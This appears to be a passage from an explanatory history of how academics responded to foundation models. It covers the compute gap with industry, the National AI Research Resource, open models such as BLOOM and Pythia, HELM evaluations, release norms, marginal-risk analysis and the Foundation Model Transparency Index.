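Bommasani and colleagues argue that foundation models were reversing a trend toward openness. During the 2010s, researchers increasingly published their code and data, and free software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch made it easier to build on other people's work. But OpenAI did not release GPT-3 and gave only a limited group access through an API, which lets people send text to the model and receive its output. It had released GPT-2 but not the model's training data. Google released BERT, but most researchers could not afford to train a similar model.

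Universities could train smaller models. Bommasani and colleagues accept that this works when size changes only how well a model performs, since scaling laws then let researchers estimate what a larger model would do. But they argue that researchers need scale "to even ask the right questions" about an ability that has appeared only in large models, as they believed was true of in-context learning.

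Later work on sudden abilities weakens this argument in some cases, because academics with a sensitive enough test can study a faint form of an ability in a small model. But nobody could tell in advance which abilities would show up faintly in small models.

Researchers did a lot of good work with small models and released models, including studies of grammar in BERT, grokking and shared failures. They could also use released models to build applications and find biases.

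Bommasani and colleagues were more worried about whether academics could find the cause of a fault after discovering it. If academics show that a language model associates Muslims with violence, they might suspect the web pages in its training data, the way the data was filtered, or the training task. To find the cause, they would have to train versions of the model that differ in only one of these respects and compare them. Training two versions twice each would cost over $18 million at Li's price, about a fifth of the annual budget that Ahmed and Wahed give for Carnegie Mellon's robotics lab. Without such experiments, outsiders can report a defect but can't show that a different design would have avoided it.

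The cost of retraining could stop companies too, and it kept OpenAI from retraining GPT-3 after test questions leaked into the training data. But a company can choose to pay, and it decides what to change in its next model.

This mattered especially because so much research relied on one model, BERT. Bommasani and colleagues call it a "somewhat arbitrary" foundation model and suggest that safer models might have to look very different. Repeatedly fine-tuning BERT would not produce such a model.

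### Concentration of power

According to Bommasani and colleagues, almost all research on building foundation models took place at large companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Huawei, or at startups such as OpenAI. They named the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, as a notable exception. They expected the cost of entry to keep rising until even startups struggled to compete, as had happened with search engines.

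In the ethics chapter, Creel and her co-authors write that if scale proves critical, a few organizations might dominate the market, as in defense or chip manufacturing. Marginalized communities would find it harder to influence how developers build the models. Government agencies that adopt the models might hand decisions to their suppliers, which would make those decisions harder to challenge. Developers could further strengthen their position through licenses that require every adapted system to send data back to them. The chapter compares this to credit scoring, in which people's use of financial products provides data to the companies that score them.

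The prediction about startups was partly wrong. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a list of notable models from the research organization Epoch AI, OpenAI produced 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other organization. Google produced 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. However, OpenAI had help from Microsoft, so its success is weak evidence about startups without a rich partner.

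### What later measurements added

In their 2023 *Science* article *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson of MIT estimated that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In image classification, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being "priced out".

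In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked at about 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic labs produced around 65% of these high-compute models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learns from protein sequences. Its team had supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, but used less than 1% of the compute behind industry's largest model. Companies' products are more likely to count as notable because they reach more people, but Besiroglu and colleagues reduced this bias by leaving out models that qualified only through wide use.

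In a sample of 94 conference papers that introduced new models, teams made up entirely of academics also released their code more often than teams entirely from industry. The academic rate was 81%, and the industry rate was estimated to be about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Surveys show that individual researchers had little computing power. According to *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of respondents, who included people in industry, had fewer than eight GPUs, while 2.2% had 1,000 or more. According to *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), 17% of academics surveyed in April 2024 said they pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters. That survey reached people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so it may not be representative. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026),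 apparently describing the same survey, reports that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for renting more.

The A6000, one of the most common GPUs in the April 2024 survey, performs up to 150 trillion operations a second. Four of them running at full speed would need almost 17 years to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training took, and they have only 192 gigabytes of memory in total. So four years after GPT-3, a typical academic was still far from able to reproduce it.

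*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies own a growing share of the largest machines, but also notes that anyone can rent computers they don't own. Renting takes money, though, and few academics in the survey did it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of experts, concluded that the compute gap between large AI companies and academic labs had widened.

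Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, one from academia, and five that the two built together. Developers offered 45 of that year's 95 models through an API and released open-source training code for only four. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a lab that keeps the same GPUs quickly falls behind.

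It is less clear whether open models have stayed as far behind private ones as Bommasani and colleagues predicted. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter open model from the Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better selection of training data. A few benchmarks can't show that the two are equally capable, but the result suggests that careful data selection can make up for some missing compute.

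### Is the division of labor healthy?

Some researchers think universities don't need to match companies' computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research is more varied and often needs little compute, while companies have reason to pursue small improvements in well-explored areas. Companies also see how their products behave with millions of users, which academics can't. Ahmed and Wahed cite a study in which academics who worked with industry produced more citation-weighted follow-up research, probably because each side specialized. On this view, companies should pay for expensive experiments and universities should look for new ideas, which is close to what Malik wanted.

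Studies of citations give this view some support. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), more compute seems to help, but some highly cited papers came from institutions with little of it. The title of a study of language-processing conferences, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), states a similar conclusion. But citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, and a university could publish many influential papers and still be unable to check a company's claims about its largest model.

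Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* says that industry and academia divided applied and basic research between them for decades, until a few companies began to erase the division. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson give the example of the Transformer, an advance in basic research that Google researchers invented and companies used in products almost immediately. Firms that dominate applied work in AI can therefore steer basic research too. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports signs that this influence is already affecting what safety researchers study.

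Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want enough capacity outside industry to audit companies' models or build alternatives in the public interest, but they don't think universities need any particular share of AI research. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that companies could give outside researchers controlled access to their models and that independent auditors could test them. These measures would help outsiders find faults and would cost much less than giving every university its own cluster. Somebody would still have to pay for more training runs to test whether a different training set or method would prevent those faults.

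## What public computing resources were proposed, and what came of them?

More than a year before the foundation models report appeared, Stanford HAI asked the US government to pay for some of the computing power that universities lacked. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) traces the idea to 2019 and the institute's two co-directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy. They wanted a National Research Cloud that would give academics affordable access to powerful computers and to datasets held by agencies such as Medicare. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), Etchemendy gives the example of a researcher at a Kansas college who could not do the large-scale AI research that companies did.

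Stanford HAI organized a letter to President Trump and Congress, and says that 22 of the country's top 30 computer science universities supported it. Amazon's cloud business and Google, both likely suppliers, backed a bill to study the idea. Congress included the bill in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The act required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, to set up a task force with the White House science office on the project, now called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

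Stanford advocated for a shared computing resource and was likely to benefit from it. Li sat on the task force, and Google also had a seat, according to RTInsights' *National AI Research Resource Task Force Forms* (2021). Li and Etchemendy also co-wrote the foundation models report, which recommends the National Research Cloud. But HAI itself named Stanford alongside Google and Microsoft as having "the deepest pockets", and a small college with no cluster of its own had more to gain from a shared one than Stanford did.

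In October 2021, Stanford HAI (2021) published a blueprint by the law professor Daniel Ho and colleagues. They recommended renting computing power from commercial cloud companies at first, because NSF already had a program for this, while the government tested building its own machines. Government machines would take longer to set up but could be cheaper for researchers who kept them constantly busy.

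### A telescope or a rented computer

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments could fund computing for AI research as they funded the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Both made possible discoveries that no single university could have paid for. Scientists also share Hubble much as they share NSF's supercomputers. Astronomers apply for time, and panels of other astronomers choose among the applications.

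But Hubble produces images that nobody else can get, while a research cloud runs on the same kinds of chips that companies have in far larger numbers. Its benefit to academics is the freedom to ask questions that companies don't ask and to publish the answers.

The collider comparison is weaker still. Thousands of physicists agree on what to measure, build detectors together and analyze the same data. Cloud time usually goes in small shares to hundreds of unrelated projects. To use a cloud the way physicists use a collider, researchers would have to pool their time to train one large model and publish its data and intermediate versions for everyone to study.

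Public ownership also matters because it can give scientists a say in a machine's rules, whereas a cloud company sets its own prices and terms and chooses which software tools to support. The argument for renting is that chips age quickly, so a cluster falls behind within a few years, while the Hubble telescope has worked since 1990. Etchemendy told *Science* that for this reason it would be "a huge mistake to build a facility like a supercomputer center", and that the cloud companies were the ones investing to stay up to date.

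### The case against the cloud

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study the social effects of technology, used Etchemendy's remark against the proposal. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), their response to the task force's request for comments, they asked it to recommend against any shared computing infrastructure. Meredith Whittaker, who had objected to the term "foundation model", was one of the four signatories.

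Their main argument was that a program meant to loosen a handful of companies' control over AI would pay those companies to extend it. The advances in AI since the early 2010s, they wrote, came from huge amounts of data and computing power, which these companies controlled. Nobody else could build infrastructure on the necessary scale in the short or medium term, so universities would license it from them. The companies also own the software environments researchers work in, so they would influence how people do AI research as well as earn money from it. Researchers and agencies that depend on a company are in a worse position to criticize or regulate it.

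AI Now Institute and Data & Society had four other objections:

- The proposal treated AI research as technical work that needs large datasets. Lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups had done much of the work on AI's harms, and most of them needed salaries and access to institutions rather than GPUs.
- Large models had documented problems with bias, surveillance and carbon emissions, and a program to build more of them would skip the question of whether society wanted them.
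- Opening government data to researchers could expose private information even after someone removed the names. Companies could also reuse academic models in products that no ethics board had reviewed.
- Supporters presented the cloud as necessary for beating China, a story that suited technology companies and military contractors and made regulation look unpatriotic.

The two groups wanted the money to go to scholarships, fellowships for social scientists in federal agencies, and forums where people could influence the design of AI systems that affect them. They also asked NSF to stop letting companies co-fund its AI research institutes.

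Whittaker developed the argument in "The Steep Cost of Capture" (2021), an essay for the computing magazine *Interactions*. She compared technology companies' influence on universities to the US military's during the Cold War, when defense money shaped which questions scientists asked. Academics who need a company's computers, data or grants have a reason to avoid work that would anger it, even if nobody threatens them. Whittaker argued that a national cloud would make this dependence official. She wanted academics to organize and to ally with technology workers and affected communities.

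Stanford supporters of the cloud wrote in The Hill that some critics thought it would strengthen the technology companies, while others thought the government should simply buy researchers commercial cloud credits. They called both objections mistaken. Their best answer is the blueprint's plan to test publicly owned machines, which would give researchers an alternative to commercial providers. They could also point out that academics without public computing already depended on companies for access to models like GPT-3. But this reply works only if the government builds the public machines, and it offers little to a historian who doesn't need one.

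### The task force's plan

The NAIRR Task Force held 11 public meetings and delivered its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It asked for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data, software and training. The government would spend the $2.25 billion in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years, so that researchers always had some recent equipment. Each round's equipment would last six years.

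An independent organization would run the resource for $55 million to $65 million a year, but it would not own most of the machines, which universities, national laboratories and companies would compete to supply. Researchers would use the resource through one website, with an open zone for ordinary work and a secure zone for sensitive data such as health records. An ethics board would help vet projects and datasets, and every user would take annual training on privacy and civil rights. These rules addressed some of the critics' concerns, but the design still relied on commercial clouds for some of the computing.

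Most users would be US-based academics, students, staff of nonprofits and federal agencies, and small companies with federal research grants. The task force proposed these routes to computing time:

- **Startup requests** would be worth about $1,000, enough for a class to use for a semester. Staff would answer within two weeks.
- **Research requests** would go to expert panels that met every three months, and larger requests would face closer review.
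- **Agency awards** would let funders such as NSF give out computing credits along with their grants.
- **Purchases** would be open to people who needed more than their free share, or who didn't qualify for one.

At the $1.50 an hour that Li of Lambda assumed for GPT-3, a startup request would cover about four weeks on one V100 GPU. Training GPT-3 on that GPU would have taken 355 years. The task force also wanted at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters, but a single project could use up much of the budget. The plan allowed an average of $375 million a year for everyone's computing, data and software, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The plan would have paid for many medium-sized experiments and perhaps an occasional large one.

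### The pilot

Congress did not provide the $2.6 billion. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told NSF to start a pilot with the resources available, and the pilot opened in January 2024. Companies supplied much of the equipment. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. NSF also paid for staff to help researchers use Nvidia's cloud, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*.

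The pilot continued after President Trump revoked Biden's order. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), it had connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with AI resources by September 2026. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. These figures show demand, but not how much computing each project received or whether any of it went toward training a large model.

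That month, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, but Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reports that it is now becoming a lasting part of NSF's infrastructure. The award is worth up to $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force had thought running the resource would require. It covers coordination and support, but it can't pay for infrastructure, according to Grantexec's summary of the grant's terms, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

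The computers have to come from elsewhere. NSF has put $20 million into Nexus, a supercomputer at Georgia Tech that will reserve at least 90% of its capacity for researchers across the country, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*. The Texas center is using a $5 million NSF award to add chips from SambaNova (2026), but these are for running existing models. A $100 million program will support up to ten regional hubs, in which states, universities, companies and donors supply the computers while NSF pays for coordination and training. With the operations center, this funding comes to $160 million, about 6% of the task force's proposed budget. The total excludes existing supercomputers and a large new NSF facility in Texas that NAIRR users will share.

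The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR more secure by formally establishing it in law. The bill has support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it when senators reintroduced it in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

Ellen Zegura, who leads computer science at NSF, describes a more modest aim than the trillion-parameter machine. In FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, she says NSF "will be priced out of" the very highest end and wants many researchers to have access one level down. She says they need to be "in shooting distance" of the top, or they will have no way to develop a new idea into a large project.

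The critics correctly predicted that a national resource would depend on the companies. But public money has so far not flowed to those companies as the critics expected, because companies donated much of the pilot's equipment and the large federal purchases never happened. Donations can still make labs dependent, because a lab that writes its software for one company's cloud will find it harder to leave.

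### Models built outside the leading companies

Other groups did not wait for Washington. A good way to compare their models is by the number of operations in training, which is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, which covers making each prediction and then correcting the parameters. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, very close to Li's figure. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of early 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

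| Model | Released in 2022 | Parameters | Training hardware | People | Operations compared with PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | February | 20 billion | 96 GPUs for about two and a half months | 17 authors | About 2% |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May | 175 billion | 992 GPUs for about two months | 19 authors | Roughly 15% |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July | 176 billion | 384 GPUs for almost four months | More than 1,000 participants | About 15% |

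EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open version of GPT-3. They published their models and their training text, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. In 2023, the group released Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 saved versions of each from different points in training. Researchers could then run some of the experiments that Bommasani and colleagues had thought academics could not afford. For example, the Pythia team repeated the last part of training with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones and found less gender stereotyping in the resulting models. The largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, so such experiments can't show whether a much larger model would respond the same way.

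EleutherAI was only partly independent, because it relied on companies for its computing. Google provided the chips for an earlier model, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B.

BigScience came closest to the Large Hadron Collider, which its organizers cited as a model. Hugging Face coordinated the project, which involved more than 1,000 researchers from over 250 institutions. They trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. Working groups chose the training text, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages and was only about 30% English. Outsiders could download the model, search its training data and study versions from earlier in training. Researchers also measured its energy use and estimated that the electricity used directly in training produced 25 tonnes of carbon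 dioxide, or about 50 tonnes with chip manufacturing and idle equipment included. France's nuclear power helped keep emissions down.

BLOOM is the best evidence against AI Now and Data & Society's claim that no institution separate from the large companies could provide computing on this scale. Nine months after the claim, a public laboratory had provided it. But they were right about the tools, because BLOOM was trained on Nvidia chips with software from Nvidia and Microsoft.

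Meta gave away the smaller OPT models and let researchers apply for the largest one, which it had built to match GPT-3. It also published the team's logbook, which records dozens of restarts after hardware failures and unstable training, giving outsiders a rare look at why such projects need experienced engineers as well as GPUs. Researchers could examine OPT's parameters directly, which OpenAI did not allow with GPT-3, but Meta had already made every decision about the model's design and data.

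BLOOM's grant works out to about €2.80 per GPU-hour. At that price, GPT-NeoX-20B would have cost about €500,000, and OPT-175B up to €4 million.

BLOOM and OPT matched GPT-3 about two years after it appeared, but by then the leading companies were developing more powerful models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a month after BLOOM's release. OpenAI never disclosed how much computing the training took, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 50 times as many as for BLOOM.

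### Borrowing everyone's computers

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest volunteer computing, in which people lend their own machines over the internet. Folding@home has used this method for years to simulate how proteins move. It works well there because each computer can simulate its own piece and send back the result later.

Training a single model on volunteers' computers is harder, because the machines have to keep combining their updates to the parameters. For a model of GPT-3's size, one full set of updates is about 700 gigabytes. Sending it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than 15 hours, and training takes tens of thousands of steps. The Learning@home project proposed splitting a network into many parts, so that each volunteer would train only a few. In 2021, some of the same researchers and their colleagues trained a Bengali language model with 40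 participants, but it had fewer than 20 million parameters.

Later projects sent less data between machines. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines from 30 providers on three continents. Each group of machines trained separately for 100 steps at a time, then compressed its changes and combined them with the others'. The providers contributed professional servers, not home computers, and the training took about a fifth as many operations as training GPT-3 had four years earlier.

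## How did university groups turn the concerns into research?

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues advised developers to test each foundation model on a representative set of likely uses and to publish the results. Few developers did this in a way that allowed comparisons, so the Stanford center ran its own tests. In November 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which tested 30 models. Members of the center and their partners elsewhere later proposed rules for releasing models and graded the companies that built them.

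### Testing every model the same way

Earlier test results were incomplete and hard to compare. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters did not test them on any of the same datasets. Even when two developers used the same dataset, one might report the score of a fine-tuned model and the other the score of a prompted one. On average, the published results for a model covered only 17.9% of HELM's core tests.

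Liang and colleagues started with a list of what people might want from a language model and then chose which parts to test, so that readers could see what was missing. They call each test a scenario, which combines a task, a kind of text and a language, such as answering questions about stories in English. They crossed 16 core scenarios with seven metrics:

- accuracy, or how often the model is right
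- calibration, or whether its confidence matches its record, so that answers it rates 70% likely turn out right about 70% of the time
- robustness, or accuracy on the worst of several altered inputs, for example with typos
- fairness, which is measured like robustness but with changes such as a switch of dialect
- bias, or how the model's output portrays different groups of people
- toxicity, or how often the output is abusive
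- efficiency, or how much time and energy the model uses

The researchers could measure 98 of the 112 combinations of core scenario and metric. They gave every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples. Another 26 scenarios covered narrower subjects such as disinformation and the copying of copyrighted books. In the end, the average model had results on 96% of the core scenarios.

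HELM cost $38,001 in fees to companies and about 19,500 hours of GPU time. At the $1.50 an hour that Li of Lambda assumed for GPT-3, the total comes to about $67,000, less than 2% of his estimate for training GPT-3 once. Universities could therefore afford to test models that were too expensive for them to build, but they still needed companies' cooperation. Google helped pay for HELM, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI provided access to models. HELM does not cover Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher because their developers did not give outsiders access.

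A ranking by accuracy would have hidden one finding about bias. The BBQ test asks about people from different social groups, and some of the questions can't be answered from the text provided. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the highest accuracy on BBQ, at 89.5%, and the next two models scored 48.4% and 44.9%. On the unanswerable questions, these three were the only models whose errors leaned toward common social stereotypes. With only three models, the pattern may not be general, but it shows why Liang and colleagues wanted several metrics for the same scenario.

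They also found the kind of gap that the 2021 report had predicted for speakers of African American English. Meta's OPT-175B was the best of the 30 models at predicting the text of tweets, but it needed about 40% more bits per byte for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White English (2.114 against 1.506, where lower is better).

HELM found that a model's score could depend heavily on the format of the prompt. On a test that asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when it rated each ending in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all four appeared in one prompt. The best format also differed from model to model, so HELM could not guarantee a fair comparison by giving every model the same prompt.

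HELM's core scenarios were all in English. Nobody knew how many of the questions had appeared in the models' training data, because most developers did not document it. Liang and colleagues also studied each model only through its text inputs and outputs. This let them compare models from 12 organizations, but when they found that OPT handled one dialect worse, they could not say which decision in its training was responsible, as Bommasani and colleagues had warned.

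The 2022 models that HELM tested are long out of date. Its lasting contribution was its method and its public record of the models' answers. Kim and colleagues later used that record to show that different models often choose the same wrong answer.

### Between open and closed

The 2021 report counted GPT-3 as not released, even though people could use it through an API. Girish Sastry, a researcher at OpenAI, thought this was too crude. In a commentary on the report for Stanford CRFM, he argued that there may be "a vast and underexplored design space" between releasing a model and not releasing it, and that academics were well placed to explore it.

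An API can return only text, or it can also return the model's vectors for the text, which allow more uses. A developer could give researchers and auditors the model's parameters, usually called its weights, while giving the public only text. Developers could also let researchers submit analyses to run remotely without taking a copy of the model, as hospitals do with medical records. Sastry also suggested putting the most protected part of the system on the user's own hardware. Each extra form of access makes criticism easier, but it also makes theft and misuse easier, and someone would have to check that the trusted auditors did not abuse their position.

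In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. Each developer was setting its own release policy, and the policies differed widely. The proposal divides a release decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. For example, a developer might give the weights to trusted colleagues, then to researchers who apply, and to the public only after enough time has passed and the model has met a safety standard.

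The middle group, researchers who apply, would go through a new review board:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it thinks they need.
2. A researcher submits two or three pages on the goals, the access required and the ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members review the proposal, including one from the developer.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or a delay.
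5. The developer makes the final decision, and if it departs from the recommendation, the public can see that it did.

The developer's veto was probably necessary to get companies to take part, but it left the board with little power. The board could embarrass a company that rejected good proposals, but it could do nothing about a company that never joined. The plan also covered only research access, not products. The leading companies have continued to decide for themselves what to release.

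The following month, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned one of EleutherAI's open models on posts from 4chan, a forum known for racist and abusive content, and let it post there thousands of times. Liang and the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich, who had co-written the board proposal, organized a public statement condemning the deployment. Without such a board, they could criticize it afterward but had no way to prevent it.

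### What an open model adds

By 2023, the argument was mostly about open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can cut off an abusive customer of its API but cannot take back published weights. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness when a model might be too dangerous to publish. The concern extended beyond Stanford, and their affiliations included the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge, Oxford, Harvard and the Montreal institute Mila.

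That October, researchers at MIT examined what a malicious user could learn from an open model about making pathogens that cause pandemics. They recommended that developers avoid spreading model weights, but they had not compared the model with what the same person could find using a search engine. Later studies by RAND, a policy research organization, and by OpenAI made this comparison. People with a language model did not do significantly better than people with only the internet, although studies like these can miss a small effect.

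This is the main example in the argument for judging marginal risk, which means the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating it. The paper had 25 authors from 16 organizations, led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford. Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords, illustrates the steps:

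1. Specify the threat and who is behind it, such as small-time criminals or a government.
2. Estimate how much of it already happens without open models.
3. List existing defenses, such as email providers' scans of messages and operating systems' warnings about malware.
4. Estimate what the open model adds, compared with closed models as well as with older technology.
5. Ask how hard it would be to strengthen the defenses.
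6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the added risk from open models depends on the threat. They judged it to be small for the automated search for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk and no good defense. They also checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse against the six steps. Many of the studies had skipped some steps, which helps explain why researchers had reached opposite conclusions.

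A weakness of the approach is that the baseline shifts with each release. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 5% easier than the one before. After 14 releases, the attack is about twice as easy. Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipate this by warning that a low marginal risk today does not prove it will stay low, and their own example is now dated. Wan and colleagues, who grade companies' transparency, noted in 2025 that several companies had said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to a level that permitted release.

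Others quickly adopted the vocabulary. President Biden's executive order had told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to report on open models. The agency cited the group's earlier policy brief in its call for comments, and its July 2024 report adopted the idea of marginal risk and recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, also repeats the six steps. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), however, most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with the alternatives.

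### Grading the companies

In October 2023, the Stanford center launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies disclose about their models, whereas HELM measures the models themselves. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. For instance, a company can earn points for naming its five largest public datasets, stating how much computation the final training run took, or publishing a policy that protects whistleblowers.

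For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could dispute them or publish more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies scored | How the team got the information | Average score | Highest score |
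|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Collected public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the team compiled six | 41 | 95 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency improved and then fell back almost to where it started. The table alone cannot show this, because the assessment changed each time. Only nine of the 2025 indicators are the same as in 2024, 55 are new, and the team made some of the others stricter. The 2024 edition included only companies willing to write a report, while the 2025 edition added several that were not, including xAI and the image company Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points.

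Comparing the same companies helps a little. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost two to six points, which harder questions could easily explain, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. The clearest evidence of a retreat comes from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

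Companies disclose the least about the subjects most important to the 2021 concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for training data, computing and other resources. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so the problem that limited HELM in 2022 remains.

People have objected to the whole idea of scoring disclosure. Soon after the first edition, researchers connected with EleutherAI complained that many indicators were about running a commercial service, so an openly published research model could lose points for lacking a company's paperwork. The Index also scores what companies disclose rather than how well they act, so a company that describes a weak safety process gets the point, while one that keeps a strong process secret does not. Every indicator counts equally, so naming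 the cloud provider, which nine of the 13 companies did in 2025, earns as many points as revealing what a model was trained on.

Some points are also easier to earn than they look. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions gave credit for useless statements, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They now give credit when a company says it lacks a piece of information, such as how much energy the training used, and names the supplier that has it. This seems fair to the company, but the public still does not get the information.

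Even so, the Index is the best evidence that academic research changed what companies did. In 2024, each company published previously unpublished information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computation their training had taken, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. But the number of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 14 to seven in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

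IBM's 95 points show that near-complete disclosure is possible. But IBM and the companies in second and third place sell to businesses, which may insist on documentation. The Index has had less effect on the companies with the most widely used models.

### Conferences, courses and papers

Some of the academic response had started before the Stanford report. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and the next year it replaced this statement with a checklist. Specially chosen reviewers examine papers that raise ethical concerns. These rules apply to authors at many universities and companies, but only after the research is finished. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review acts earlier by requiring researchers to address a project's risks before they receive certain grants. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues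 modeled their review board on both.

Universities responded more directly in their teaching. In early 2022, Liang and two colleagues taught a Stanford course on large language models that had two lectures on harms near the start, and its notes were public. Princeton offered a graduate course on large language models that autumn. Such courses mattered because so many people were new to the field.

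In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) studied 16,979 papers on language models posted on arXiv between January 2018 and September 2023. Half of the first authors in 2023 had never co-written a paper on language processing.

Of the papers whose authors' employers could be identified, 85% had at least one academic author and 32% had at least one from industry. The shares overlap because more than half of the industry papers were collaborations with universities. Academic papers outnumbered industry papers by 2.3 to 1 before 2023 and by 3.3 to 1 in 2023. The share from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% to 13.0%, perhaps because these companies had become more secretive.

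Academics wrote most of the papers, although companies built almost all the largest models. Among the 50 most cited papers of 2023, 23 presented a new model, and 19 of those had an author from industry. Another 17 evaluated existing models, and 12 of those had an academic author. Academics were also more likely than companies to study bias and harm.

In 2023, 16% of the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category were about language models, up from 0.8% before 2023. The share of language-model research that dealt with the models' societal implications quadrupled. Movva and colleagues cannot say what caused these increases, and ChatGPT is a more obvious explanation than the 2021 report.

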